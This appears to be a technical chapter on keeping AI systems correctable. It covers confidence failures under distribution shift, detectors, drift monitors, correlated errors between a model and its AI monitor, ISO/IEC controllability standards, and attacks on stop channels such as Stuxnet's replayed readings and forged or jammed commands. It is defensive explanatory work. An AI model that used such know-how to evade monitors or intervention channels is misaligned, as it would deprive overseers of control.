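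The correction becomes less reliable the more the inputs in use differ from the test data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that as inputs shift further from the training data, withholding low-confidence outputs becomes worse at separating errors from correct answers. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested withholding rules on two language models under shifted conditions, with a target of at most 10% errors. Under one common rule, the models answered 54% and 74% of inputs and got 24.5% and 12.1% of those wrong. The rule's guarantee covers a different quantity, so a developer who relied on it to meet the 10% target would have misread it.

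Numerical predictions have the same problem. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods that give a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. On familiar data, the methods designed to guarantee that rate came close to it or exceeded it. On severe shifts, such as concrete older than any in the training data, 11 of the methods averaged only 40% to 75%. The other method stayed near 95% on the cases it answered, but it withheld 85% of its answers, and on concrete the ranges it did give contained the true value only 67% of the time.

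### Detectors on realistic shifts

Detectors that work well on ordinary photographs can fail badly on other kinds of images. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) tested nine detectors on the same image model, first with ordinary photographs and then with microscope images of bowel tissue.

| Detector | AUROC, plant and animal photographs | AUROC, tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Highest label probability | 87.9% | 29.9% |
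| Match with the label's name | 97.7% | 31.2% |
| Distance from known images | 93.1% | 79.6% |

A hospital that chose the detector with the best score on photographs would have got results worse than chance. Wisell and Sekeh found that a sample of 50 labelled images from the new domain was enough to identify the four detectors that had reversed, so a buyer can check for this before relying on one. The sample needs to include both familiar and unfamiliar images.

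*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 24 detectors on three kinds of medical image. On unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, the detector based on the highest label probability had an average AUROC of 53%. One classifier had learned to recognise instruments in gallbladder operations. When it labelled an image "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic surgery on pigs, which involved different instruments.

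The best detector, which measures distance at several layers of the network, averaged 96%, compared with 81% for the second-best. However, its developers tune it with examples of unfamiliar images, and it was much better at detecting a different scanner than a new type of cell from the same scanner.

### Monitoring for drift

Some changes are invisible in any single input. If a call centre's callers change from half women to mostly women, each call still sounds familiar. A drift monitor therefore compares a batch of recent inputs with the test data. Suppose the test set was 50% women and 560 of the last 1,000 callers were women. The difference, measured in standard errors, is:

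z = (0.56 − 0.50) ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 3.8

Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference this large. But with 100,000 callers, a share of 50.6% gives the same z. The invented recogniser has error rates of 12% for women and 6% for men, so the larger shift adds 0.36 percentage points to the overall error and the smaller one adds only 0.036. It makes sense to set the alarm by the likely effect on errors as well as by statistical significance.

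For inputs with many attributes, developers can train a second classifier to tell recent inputs from test data. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no drift. Neither kind of monitor can detect a change in which answers are correct, such as one caused by a new tax law. Someone has to check a sample of recent outputs to find such a change. TS 25058 recommends evaluating correctness on data from actual use. When a monitor finds drift, the guide suggests analysing whether the system needs to adapt, planning the change and carrying it out, for example by retraining the model.

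### Four fallbacks and what they cost

TS 25058 lists four kinds of fallback, which should also be ready to take over if the model produces no output at all.

| Fallback | Main cost | How it can fail together with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Manual queue | Wages and delay | The event that confuses the model also floods the queue |
| Rule of thumb | Crude decisions | The rule relies on the same faulty sensor |
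| Statistical model | Often less accurate on ordinary inputs | Its data has the same gaps |
| Separate AI system | A second model to run and test | Both models find the same inputs hard |

The cost of a manual queue depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs a day, of which 100 lie outside its domain. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

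real alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

That makes 2,088 alarms, of which about 4% are real. Checking them at a minute each takes about 35 hours a day, roughly the work of five people, and ten unfamiliar inputs still get through. Catching all 100 would barely change the workload. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would cut the checking to about three hours a day, and nearly half of the alarms would then be real. Besides adding to wages, frequent false alarms may lead people to stop taking alarms seriously.

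These invented rates are also optimistic. A detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 2% of familiar ones must have an AUROC of at least 88% (0.90 × 0.98). The second-best detector in the medical tests scored below that on two of the three kinds of image.

The workload can also rise suddenly. If 5,000 of the 100,000 inputs were unfamiliar, the same detector would raise 6,400 alarms, which would take 107 hours to check. Waymo's driverless taxis faced a similar surge when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed responses. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation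 authority, at least three Waymo vehicles obstructed emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted in Fortune (2025), called it an "operational management failure" and not an apparent fault in the cars' software. An operator who staffs for an average day will be short of people in such an event.

Rules of thumb are easy to implement and inspect, but they can be wrong for the situation. Koopman notes that driverless cars generally stop and send a request for help when their uncertainty is high. Stopping is sensible on an empty street but can be harmful in front of a fire engine.

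A statistical model is not automatically safer than a neural network. In tests by Lawal and colleagues, Gaussian processes, a long-established statistical method, sometimes predicted ranges that contained every true value only because they were twice as wide as the whole spread of the data, which made them of little use to an engineer.

A separate AI system can answer quickly and in large volumes, but it often makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and more accurate models agreed more often. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same 17, so switching between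 these models cannot help with those problems.

### When the model is confidently wrong

A critic can object that confidence fails exactly where the system needs it most. The robotic surgery images would pass a confidence threshold more easily than familiar ones, and raising the threshold would mostly withhold good answers. The usual reply is to add a monitor that is independent of the model. How much this helps depends on how often both are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

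both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose the model accepts 10% of false statements and a second model checks it:

| Monitor's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

The two correlations come from their tests of 15 language models, in which they read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the verdicts, it was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Using a monitor from another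 company is therefore weak evidence of independence, and using a more accurate monitor may help more.

A monitor is more likely to be independent of the system it checks if it uses different information. Ariane 5's backup unit was not independent, because it ran the same software as the main one. A car's rain sensor does not depend on the camera's images, and a check that an order is for a part the company sells does not depend on the speech recogniser's confidence score. But a rain sensor will not detect a fallen tree, and a misheard order may still name a real part. Such monitors catch only the kinds of failure their designers expected, so developers still need to check a random sample of the outputs that raised no alarm.

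## What a system needs so that a person can intervene

An alarm from a monitor helps only if the person who receives it can still change what the system does. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification usually cited by its number, TS 8200, covers what the system must provide for this. Controllability is the property that lets a controller, whether a person or another program, intervene in how an AI system works. A system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

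- it can show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it;
- it can accept the controller's instructions and carry them out, which changes its state.

The operator of a delivery robot needs a stop command to prevent an accident, even with a perfect live display. They also need the display, because without it they have to guess when to use the command.

ISO/IEC describe a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that performs the task and one that makes control possible. This suggests that developers should keep the controls separate from the model. For example, if they write a robot's stop function as ordinary code between the model and the wheels, it will work even if the model misinterprets the situation.

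### Safe, unsafe and out-of-control states

A state is a stage of a system's operation that someone can recognise from the system's internal parameters or visible behaviour. A car's speed and steering angle vary continuously, so designers group the values into a few named states, such as "paused". ISO/IEC recommend that each state be meaningful for the task, last long enough for testers to examine it, be observable through means such as logs, and be reachable through defined operations. They accept that the list of states may never be complete for a deep learning system, because nobody can work out all of the model's possible outputs in advance.

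A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any uncertain state. If the operator's video from the delivery robot freezes, the robot may be waiting at the kerb or rolling into the road. An operator who assumes it is waiting will do nothing, even if it is moving. Treating the state as unsafe means stopping the robot at once, though some of these stops will be unnecessary.

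An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out workable instructions. ISO/IEC list broken communications, defects, lack of resources and security problems as possible causes. A robot that loses its signal in an underpass is out of control even if it is driving well. The operator can't do anything by then, so the developers have to prepare the response beforehand, for example by making the robot stop after two seconds without a signal. The Hong Kong Transport Department similarly requires remote-controlled parking to end immediately if certain operating requirements are no longer met.

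Failing at the task is different from being unsafe. ISO/IEC give the example of a bank's AI system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will not repay. The system has failed, but by their account it has not entered an unsafe state. A system can also be unsafe while doing its task correctly, as when a drone follows its programmed route exactly and hits a crane that was put up the day before.

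The loan example is debatable because a safe state has no unwanted consequences, and the applicant presumably did not want a refusal. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, an overseer may have to reverse such a decision. Anyone defining safe states for a system that makes decisions about people therefore first has to decide whose unwanted consequences count.

### One intervention, step by step

The following table describes a hypothetical car that parks itself while its driver stands nearby with a phone app. The table models the car as a finite state machine, which has a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

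| State | What the car does | Who has the steering and pedals | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Parks itself | Software | "Pause" leads to paused; "stop" or a lost phone connection leads to stopped |
| Paused | Stands still, ready to continue | Software | "Resume" leads to driving, "take over" to manual, "stop" to stopped |
| Manual | Follows the driver | Driver | "Hand back" leads to paused, "stop" to stopped |
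| Stopped | Stands still with the motor off and the parking brake on | Nobody | A restart procedure leads to paused |

Some transitions need more than an instruction. The car always stops when a person presses "stop", but it resumes only when the person presses "resume" and the space behind the car is clear.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives an example that fits this car. The driver notices the car is about to roll over the unprotected soil around a tree. The app shows "driving", so she knows the software is in charge, and she taps "pause". The pause function is one of the car's control points, the places where a controller can act on it. The software applies the brakes and the car slows to a stop. The app should change to "paused" only when the wheels have stopped.

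She gets in and presses "take over". The software releases the steering and pedals (disengagement of control), she takes them over (engagement), and the display confirms that she has them. These steps make up a transfer of control. The car's movement has not changed yet, because a transfer hands over the control points without using them. The steering and pedals are her span of control, the subset of control points that serve her purpose. The car has other control points that she does not need for this, such as the software update function.

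She steers around the soil, stops and hands the controls back. The car is paused again, and when she taps "resume", the software finishes parking.

The handover would be riskier in a moving car. If the software released the steering before the driver took hold, nobody would be steering for a moment. If it released the steering too late, the software and the driver might steer in different directions. Developers can prevent this by making the handover an atomic operation, which either happens completely or not at all. ISO/IEC suggest that if a transition fails, the system can go back to its original state and try again, but this takes time. In the example, a failed takeover does no harm because the car stays paused.

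Every intervention has a cost, which ISO/IEC define as the resources it uses and its effects on the surroundings. Here the driver loses a minute and may hold up the car behind. BSI's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, the original proposal for the specification, calls for transfers of control to be easy to carry out, with limits on time, space, energy and complexity and little interruption to either side. A takeover that needs a password and a ten-minute restart would meet the two conditions, but few people would use it.

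Some side effects are permanent. If an operator halts an AI-controlled kiln halfway through a firing, restarting it will not save the tiles. ISO/IEC advise particular care with irreversible effects in manufacturing and materials processing. Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, point out that people can sometimes reverse the impact of an action even when they cannot reverse the action itself. For example, an insurer that has sent a letter wrongly rejecting a claim can still pay it.

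### Whether there is enough time

An intervention prevents harm only if all of its steps together take less time than the hazard takes to cause it:

t(detection) + t(alert) + t(decision) + t(transfer) + t(state change) < t(hazard)

Suppose the car is reversing at 1 metre per second towards a post 3 metres away, so it will hit the post in 3 seconds. The driver relies on the app to warn her. The figures below are invented, and real drivers' reaction times vary widely.

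| Step | Good phone connection | Poor phone connection |
|---|---|---|
| The car's sensors detect the post | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| The warning reaches the phone | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |
| The driver decides and presses "pause" | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| The command reaches the car and takes effect | 0.3 s | 0.7 s |
| The car brakes to a halt | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| **Total** | **2.6 s** | **3.4 s** |

With the good connection she stops the car in time, and with the poor one she doesn't. The rule is slightly too strict, because the car covers less ground while it is braking. If it slows by 2 metres per second every second, its stopping distance is:

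distance = speed × time before braking + speed² ÷ (2 × 2)

With the good connection, the car stops after 1 × 2.1 + 0.25 = 2.35 metres, 65 centimetres short of the post. With the poor connection, it needs 3.15 metres to stop, so it hits the post at more than three-quarters of its original speed.

Developers cannot do much about the driver's 1.2 seconds, but they can limit the car's speed. With the good connection, any speed up to about 1.24 metres per second is slow enough. At 2 metres per second, the car would need 5.2 metres. Developers can also use a sensor that detects the post from 5 metres away, which gives the driver two more seconds.

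The condition has to hold for slow reactions as well as average ones. With the good connection, the driver has up to 1.85 seconds to decide. If one driver in ten takes longer, one intervention in ten fails, even though the average driver has time to spare.

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon brings a car across a car park to its owner, who can stop it by releasing a button in a phone app. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation into the feature in January 2025. Its *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025) mentions multiple reports of crashes in which users had too little time to react, some involving an earlier version of the feature. The agency planned to examine whether delays in the app's connection lengthened the stopping distance.

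NHTSA's closing report, *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), counts 159 incidents in millions of sessions. Of the incidents, 97 were crashes, and nobody was hurt. The report gives no figure for connection delays, so the evidence that they caused crashes is still anecdotal. There is better evidence on whether users could observe the car's state. The app did not give them a complete view around the car, which made it harder to tell whether the car was about to hit something. In two other crashes, snow had covered the front cameras, and neither user stopped the car, although both could see the obstructed picture in the app.

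Tesla responded with six software updates, all of which improved what the car could detect, such as a blocked camera or a parking gate. Better detection reduces the need for a person to intervene but doesn't make interventions faster. NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, but it did not rule out a defect.

UN Regulation 79, which covers remote-controlled parking in many countries, requires the driver to stay within 6 metres and keep operating the remote control while the car moves, so that the driver stays close and attentive. UNECE's *UN R79* (2021) records a proposal to accept continuous movement by the driver instead, and a British expert's question about how such a driver would know how to stop the car. A later draft, UNECE's *Proposal for Supplements to the 03 and 04 series of amendments*, would extend the range to 15 metres, partly on the grounds that longer-range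 systems have been in use for years without negative feedback. A driver 15 metres away will probably find it harder to see a low post behind the car, though the extra distance makes little difference to the radio signal.

### When stopping is dangerous

Designers have to work out the safe state for each situation, and a single button that cuts the power may be the wrong control for some of them. A car can safely stop in a car park, but in a busy tunnel a stationary car may cause a collision, and if there is a fire ahead, its passengers may be trapped in the smoke. The safe state there may be parked in the next emergency bay, so the car has to keep driving to reach it. A ventilator that stops leaves its patient without air, so it might instead fall back to a fixed breathing pattern and sound an alarm until a nurse arrives.

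Sometimes a system has only risky options left. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, as reproduced by MarkLines, lets the driver override the system at any time. When the system needs the driver to take over, it switches off any film or game on the car's displays, and if the driver still does not respond properly, it must be able to stop the car. Stopping on a motorway is risky, but presumably less so than driving on into conditions the system cannot handle.

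Makers of industrial machines have dealt with this problem for decades. Electrical safety standards define three categories of stop. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* and Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*, which covers the US standard NFPA 79, describe them in similar terms.

| Category | What happens to the power | Suitable in an emergency |
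|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once, and the machine runs down without control | Yes |
| 1 | The motors keep power until they have brought the machine to a halt, then lose it | Yes |
| 2 | The motors keep power during and after the stop | No |

The last column follows wenglor's *Stop Category*, from a maker of industrial sensors, which restricts category 2 to changes of operating mode.

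Cutting a machine's power immediately, known as a category 0 stop, can take longer to stop it than braking with the motor. Suppose a heavy drum turns ten times a second, and friction alone slows it by half a turn per second every second. After a category 0 stop, it keeps turning for 20 seconds. A motor that brakes ten times as hard as friction stops it in two. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while a machine is running down. Losing power can also release a load. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, notes that when a robot's hydraulic line bursts or leaks, the loss of pressure may let an arm drop on a worker.

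Category 1 has the opposite weakness, since it relies on the motors and their controller working during the stop. If the controller has failed, category 0 may be better. A *Product manual* for robots with ABB's IRC5 controller describes a compromise. By default, the motors brake the arm, and the controller cuts their power after about a second.

In these terms, "paused" in the parking car resembles category 2, because the car is stationary but ready to move. "Stopped" resembles category 1. The driver can press "pause" to avoid hitting a tree, but she should press "stop" if the software seems to be malfunctioning.

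### Intervention as a temporary exception

Schmidt and Herrmann treated intervention as a question of user interface design and were less concerned with emergencies. A driver who parks by hand makes a correction every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With a parking assistant, the driver only chooses a space and starts the manoeuvre. Schmidt and Herrmann argue that people find it hard to watch an automated process for long and then react in a crisis, and that watching is pointless while everything goes as the user expects. They propose that people intervene only in exceptional cases, through an interface that unobtrusively shows what the system is doing, suggests ways to intervene and carries out interventions immediately.

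Schmidt and Herrmann use the automatic emergency brake in lorries to show what goes wrong without such an interface. The brake may engage unnecessarily when a car cuts in from a slip road, so some drivers switch it off. They then forget to switch it on again, which according to Schmidt and Herrmann regularly causes motorway accidents. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends the brake for a preset time, after which the brake switches itself back on and notifies the driver. *From Interaction to Intervention*, by Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, goes further and proposes that the design could make frequent suspensions difficult, or require two people to start a suspension and let either of them end it.

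Herrmann counts something as an intervention only if it is limited in time. During an intervention, the system stays active in the background, and it takes over again afterwards. An emergency stop shuts the system down, and people hesitate to use it because restarting may be slow and expensive. A permanent change is a reconfiguration. If a driver suspends the brake at every slip road, for example, someone should reconfigure it.

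Herrmann divides interventions into six levels, for systems that control something continuously and for systems that make single decisions.

| Level | What the person does | Continuous control | Single decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects its decision | Halts parking until some children have passed | Delays one warehouse order until a storm is over |
| 2 | Takes over or amends the decision | Drives by hand past roadworks | Changes the quantity in one order |
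| 3 | Temporarily changes data, thresholds or rules | Lowers the car's speed on a scenic road | Removes certain goods from priority handling |
| 4 | Makes such a change as an experiment | Raises a heating system's alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needed | Avoids a route to see whether another is faster |
| 5 | Makes a change that takes effect over a future period | Reduces garden watering for several days | Delays a type of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
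| 6 | Allows for effects on several linked processes | Delays several household appliances until the sun is out | Holds an order for a court ruling although other deliveries depend on it |

One case can involve several levels. Suppose an AI system warns that a factory pump is about to fail because its pressure is fluctuating. The plant operator may reject the warning and keep a spare pump ready (level 1), or raise the threshold for the warning (level 3). She may then check old records to see whether the system would still have caught past failures with the higher threshold (level 4). In doing so, she also learns how far she can trust the system.

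The levels rise with mental effort, which Herrmann measures mainly by how much planning the person has to do. The order comes from a psychological theory, not experiments, and parts of it are doubtful. Steering by hand through roadworks takes little planning, but it probably demands more attention than lowering the car's speed, which ranks one level higher. Herrmann says nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface of this kind, so its benefits are hard to test. Exceptional situations are also difficult to reproduce in a laboratory.

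Some individual ways to intervene are closer to practice. In September 2025, CLEPA and OICA, the trade associations of car suppliers and carmakers, proposed in *UN R79* (2025) letting drivers slow a remote parking manoeuvre or stop it earlier than the system would.

Herrmann also wants the interface to let people correct only the part that has gone wrong. The driver who worries about the tree could stand in front of it so that the sensors register an obstacle, tell the software to turn further away from obstacles, or take over only the changes of direction. The interface should always show who is in control and when an intervention begins and ends. As a warning, Herrmann and colleagues cite the 2013 crash landing of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco, in which the pilots wrongly believed that the automatic throttle was still maintaining their speed.

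### Where Herrmann and the standard differ

The criterion for intervention in ISO/IEC 25059 is whether it comes in time to prevent harm or hazard. An emergency stop counts if it leads to a safe state, however long the restart takes, but slowing a vehicle down to enjoy the view does not. Herrmann does count slowing down for the view as intervention, and treats the emergency stop as an alternative to intervention. Much of what Herrmann describes would come under user controllability in the standard.

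Developers need to ask whether the automation is the safeguard or the hazard, and the answer matters most when an intervention ends. If it is the safeguard, the intervention should expire by itself. A lorry's emergency brake, for example, should switch itself back on, because the lorry is more dangerous without it. If the automation is the hazard, a person should have to approve the restart. A delivery robot that has stopped recognising pedestrians should not restart automatically after 30 seconds, because its fault will still be there.

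Herrmann would even allow the system to end an intervention that might lead to danger. This could help a driver who has taken over and is drifting out of the lane. But if the system has misjudged the danger, it would take control away from the person correcting it.

The two approaches can also support each other. People may put off pressing an emergency stop because restarting takes a long time, but a pause that is easy to undo lets them act while they are still unsure. A factory worker who thinks she may have seen a hand near a robot will probably press "pause" sooner than a button that halts production for an hour.

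### Testing the controls

TS 25058, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), also explains how to test control functions. It lists the tests under user controllability, but they suit intervenability equally well. Evaluators need a working system, test cases written for its controls, and tools that can send instructions, observe the response and measure delays. They test every required function and useful combinations of functions, such as pausing, taking over and handing back control.

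Correctness means that a correct instruction has the expected effect and an incorrect one leaves the system in its current state. If the tester sends "resume" while the parking car is stopped, the car should stay stopped. It makes sense to test the display too, by comparing what it shows with what the wheels are doing. An app that shows "paused" while the car is still rolling fails the first condition of controllability, even if the brakes work.

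Duration is the time a function takes, in total or for one of its steps. For systems in risky surroundings, ISO/IEC advise checking important steps separately, such as the transfer of control. The time condition can supply the threshold. In the example with the post, the command has to take effect within 0.95 seconds if every other step takes as long as it does with a good connection. Suppose 98% of commands take 0.3 seconds and the other 2% take 1.5. The average is 0.32 seconds, well under the threshold, but one command in 50 comes too late. Evaluators should report the slowest results as well as the average. Their tools send the commands automatically, so this test leaves out the time a person needs to decide.

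Reliability means that a function behaves consistently, especially when something else has gone wrong. Testers can check this by causing faults on purpose, which is called fault injection. They might cut the phone connection just as the driver presses "pause", in which case the car should go to "stopped" by itself. They might also overload the car's processor or freeze the picture in the app. Testers need thousands of attempts to show that failures of "pause" are rare. The result covers only the faults they injected, so a car that passed every test with a broken phone connection might still fail with snow on its cameras.

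The last measure is the number of operations the controller has to carry out, including those in intermediate steps. If the driver has to unlock her phone, open the app, select the car and tap "pause", she has to carry out four operations. At 0.8 seconds each, they take 3.2 seconds, and by then the car has already hit the post. If she only has to let go of a button she is holding down, she has to carry out one operation.

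## Why intervention is a security requirement, and how it is protected

A driver who uses a phone app to stop her car while it parks itself needs the signal to reach the car, and strangers must not be able to send it. In August 2023, somebody halted about 20 trains in north-western Poland by broadcasting the railway's emergency stop signal, a sequence of three tones on an ordinary radio frequency. The trains could not check who had sent it. The stop function was still good by the measures in TS 25058, because it was quick, reliable and took a single operation.

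### Security or safety

ISO/IEC give no reason for placing intervenability under security. Their explanation of it deals with unsafe states and harm, and mentions no attackers. The best argument for the placement comes from its neighbours. In the draft second edition that CEN circulated, security also covers confidentiality, integrity, non-repudiation, accountability, authenticity and resistance. A stop command depends on most of these:

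- authenticity, so that a delivery robot can tell that the command came from its operator;
- integrity, so that nobody can change "stop" into "resume" on the way;
- accountability and non-repudiation, so that an investigator can find out who sent the command and the sender cannot plausibly deny it;
- resistance, so that the command still gets through during an attack.

A 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant shows what can happen when intervention mechanisms are not secured. The attackers put malware, now known as Triton, on the plant's safety controllers, which shut equipment down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Anyone who controls these devices can disable that protection and then create dangerous conditions. Staff noticed the attack only because a fault in the malware apparently caused the controllers to shut the plant down. The controllers could have passed a safety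 test a month before the break-in.

The argument against placing intervention under security is that preventing hazards belongs under safety. Most hazards, such as snow covering a camera or a tree falling across the road, involve no attacker. The committee could not use a safety heading at first, because the parent standard, ISO/IEC 25010, gained its separate safety characteristic a few months after ISO/IEC 25059 came out. That characteristic includes hazard warning, which covers warnings given early enough for someone to react. The draft therefore puts the warning under safety and the reaction under security, which is hard to defend.

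Intervenability fits better under safety, given its purpose. Listing it under security is still a useful reminder to plan for deliberate attacks, because safety engineers have traditionally estimated how often parts fail by chance. The listing may also determine who does the testing. A security team might encrypt a robot's stop command well but never measure how far the robot rolls after receiving it. A developer can avoid this by writing two requirements, for example that the robot halts within 1.5 metres of a stop command, and that it restarts only for people on an approved list.

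### An older meaning in German data protection

Privacy researchers in Germany used the word "intervenability" (*Intervenierbarkeit*) well before the ISO committee did. The three classic goals of computer security are confidentiality, integrity and availability. In 2009, Martin Rost and Andreas Pfitzmann proposed adding goals that protect the people described in the data, and intervenability became one of them, alongside transparency and unlinkability (keeping data collected for different purposes apart). The state of Schleswig-Holstein wrote all six goals into its data protection law in 2012, and Germany's data protection authorities later included them in their Standard Data Protection Model.

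In this sense, a system is intervenable if people can effectively exercise their rights over their own data. Suppose a credit agency has confused a woman with a debtor of the same name. She is entitled to a correction, but that right is of little use if the agency's software cannot change an individual record, or if the wrong entry returns from a backup a week later. The agency must also be able to stop using the record while it investigates, and to reverse a decision that a computer based on that record.

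The German goal benefits people whose data the system holds, whereas in ISO/IEC 25059 an operator acts to prevent harm. The standard links intervenability to controllability, not data protection, so the German goal may be the source of the term or just an earlier use of the same word. If it is the source, that would help explain why the standard places intervenability under security, because the German goals extended the security goals.

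*Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering* (Hansen, Jensen and Rost, 2015) arranges the six goals in opposing pairs and sets intervenability against integrity. For example, a log that nobody can alter protects well against fraud, but it also prevents anyone from deleting a customer's data.

### When an operator's command counts as interference

Robustness conflicts with intervenability in the same way. ISO/IEC 25059 lists "external interference" among the circumstances in which a robust system stays correct, and a stop command is external interference. Under a literal reading, a robot that keeps delivering parcels after its operator presses "stop" counts as robust.

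Robustness and human intervention are compatible only if the system can tell an authorised command from an attack. It has to check where the command came from, whether the sender has proved their identity, and whether that person may give this command, because an attacker's "stop" has the same content as the operator's. Language models make this check harder because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text. A model trained to resist prompt injection might also disregard a genuine instruction that arrives by an unusual route. This is another reason to put the stop function in ordinary code outside the model.

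Some commands will remain doubtful, and designers have to decide what the system does with them. Suppose a robot receives a command that it cannot verify, and q is the probability that the command is genuine. Ignoring a genuine "stop" costs €10,000 on average, because of accidents, and obeying a fake one costs €5 for a late parcel. The robot should obey if

q × 10,000 > (1 − q) × 5, which means q > 0.0005

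For a "resume" command, the costs are reversed. Ignoring a genuine command costs €5 and obeying a fake one costs €10,000, so the robot should obey only if q is above 0.9995. The robot should therefore accept almost any stop command but almost no restart command that hasn't been verified.

The answer is different where stopping is itself dangerous. If a fake "stop" to a ventilator does as much harm as ignoring a genuine one, the threshold rises to 0.5. The number of machines one message can reach also matters, since a thousand robots that halt at once may block ambulances. Attackers also influence q, because once people know that a machine stops for anyone, most of the stops it receives may be malicious. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

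### Five ways the channel can fail

The intervention channel is everything an intervention passes through, from the operator's display and login to the part that carries out the command. The table shows what an attacker could do to a delivery robot's channel.

| Failure | Example | Main protection | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Someone jams the radio, so "stop" never arrives | A separate path; a defined state on loss of contact | A jammer can stop the robot at will |
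| Delayed | "Stop" arrives four seconds late | Regular contact messages with a time limit | The robot moves until the limit |
| Forged | A stranger sends "resume" | Signed commands | A thief may steal the key |
| Replayed | A stranger records a genuine "resume" and sends it again | A counter in every signed command | The robot must remember the count after a restart |
| Taken over | A stranger logs in as the operator | Two-person approval for risky commands; logs | Both accounts may fall |

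The operator's console signs each command by using a secret key to calculate a signature from the robot's number, the command, a counter and the time. The robot has a matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them, so a thief who takes one robot apart cannot command the others. If someone changes "stop" to "resume", the signature no longer matches the command. If someone resends command 57 after the robot has accepted command 58, the signature is valid, but the robot rejects the command because its counter is too low.

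Signatures don't help when a message never arrives. To handle lost messages, the console can send a signed contact message every half second, and the robot stops when several in a row are missing. Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and each message has an independent 1% chance of being lost.

| Missing messages before it stops | Distance it covers meanwhile | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
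| 2 | 1.5 m | about 17 a day |
| 3 | 2.25 m | about one every 6 days |
| 4 | 3 m | about one every 19 months |

Real losses come in clusters, for example in an underpass, so the longer limits would cause more needless stops than this. A second path can reduce these stops, but only if it fails independently of the first. Wi-Fi and a mobile network are not independent if both need the same login server.

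Attackers can also falsify what the operator sees. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing their speed while replaying recordings of normal readings so that nobody would step in. The robot's status reports therefore need signatures and counters too.

Two-person approval makes it harder for an attacker to take over, but also harder for supervisors to intervene. Suppose each of two supervisors can respond in time on 90% of occasions, and an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing each login, all independently. Compared with relying on one designated supervisor, requiring both to approve lowers the attacker's chance of success from 1% to 0.01%, but also lowers the chance of a timely intervention from 90% to 81%.

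| Rule | A genuine command succeeds | The attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Either supervisor can act alone | 99% | 2% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 0.01% |

It makes sense to let either supervisor stop the robot and to require both for a restart. Herrmann and colleagues propose the same principle for the emergency brake in lorries.

Logs help investigators find a takeover and can deter insiders, but they do not prevent one. An intruder with full access may delete them, so the system should immediately send copies to a machine that the operator's account cannot change.

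### When the login locks out the operator

Many systems temporarily lock an account after five wrong passwords. An attacker who doesn't know the operator's password can therefore lock the operator out by entering five wrong ones just before an attack. Even without an attacker, an operator in a hurry may mistype a long password or have left the phone that generates the login code in another room.

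IEC 62443, the international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, deals with this directly. Part 3-3, from 2013, calls a function essential if the plant needs it to protect health, safety and the environment or to keep its equipment available. Among its examples is the operator's ability to see and manipulate the equipment, which is very nearly intervenability. Security measures must not harm essential functions unless a risk assessment justifies it. In particular:

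- the system must not lock accounts that people need for essential functions, even temporarily;
- recording an operator's actions must not noticeably slow the system's response;
- identity checks must not prevent an automatic safety shutdown from starting.

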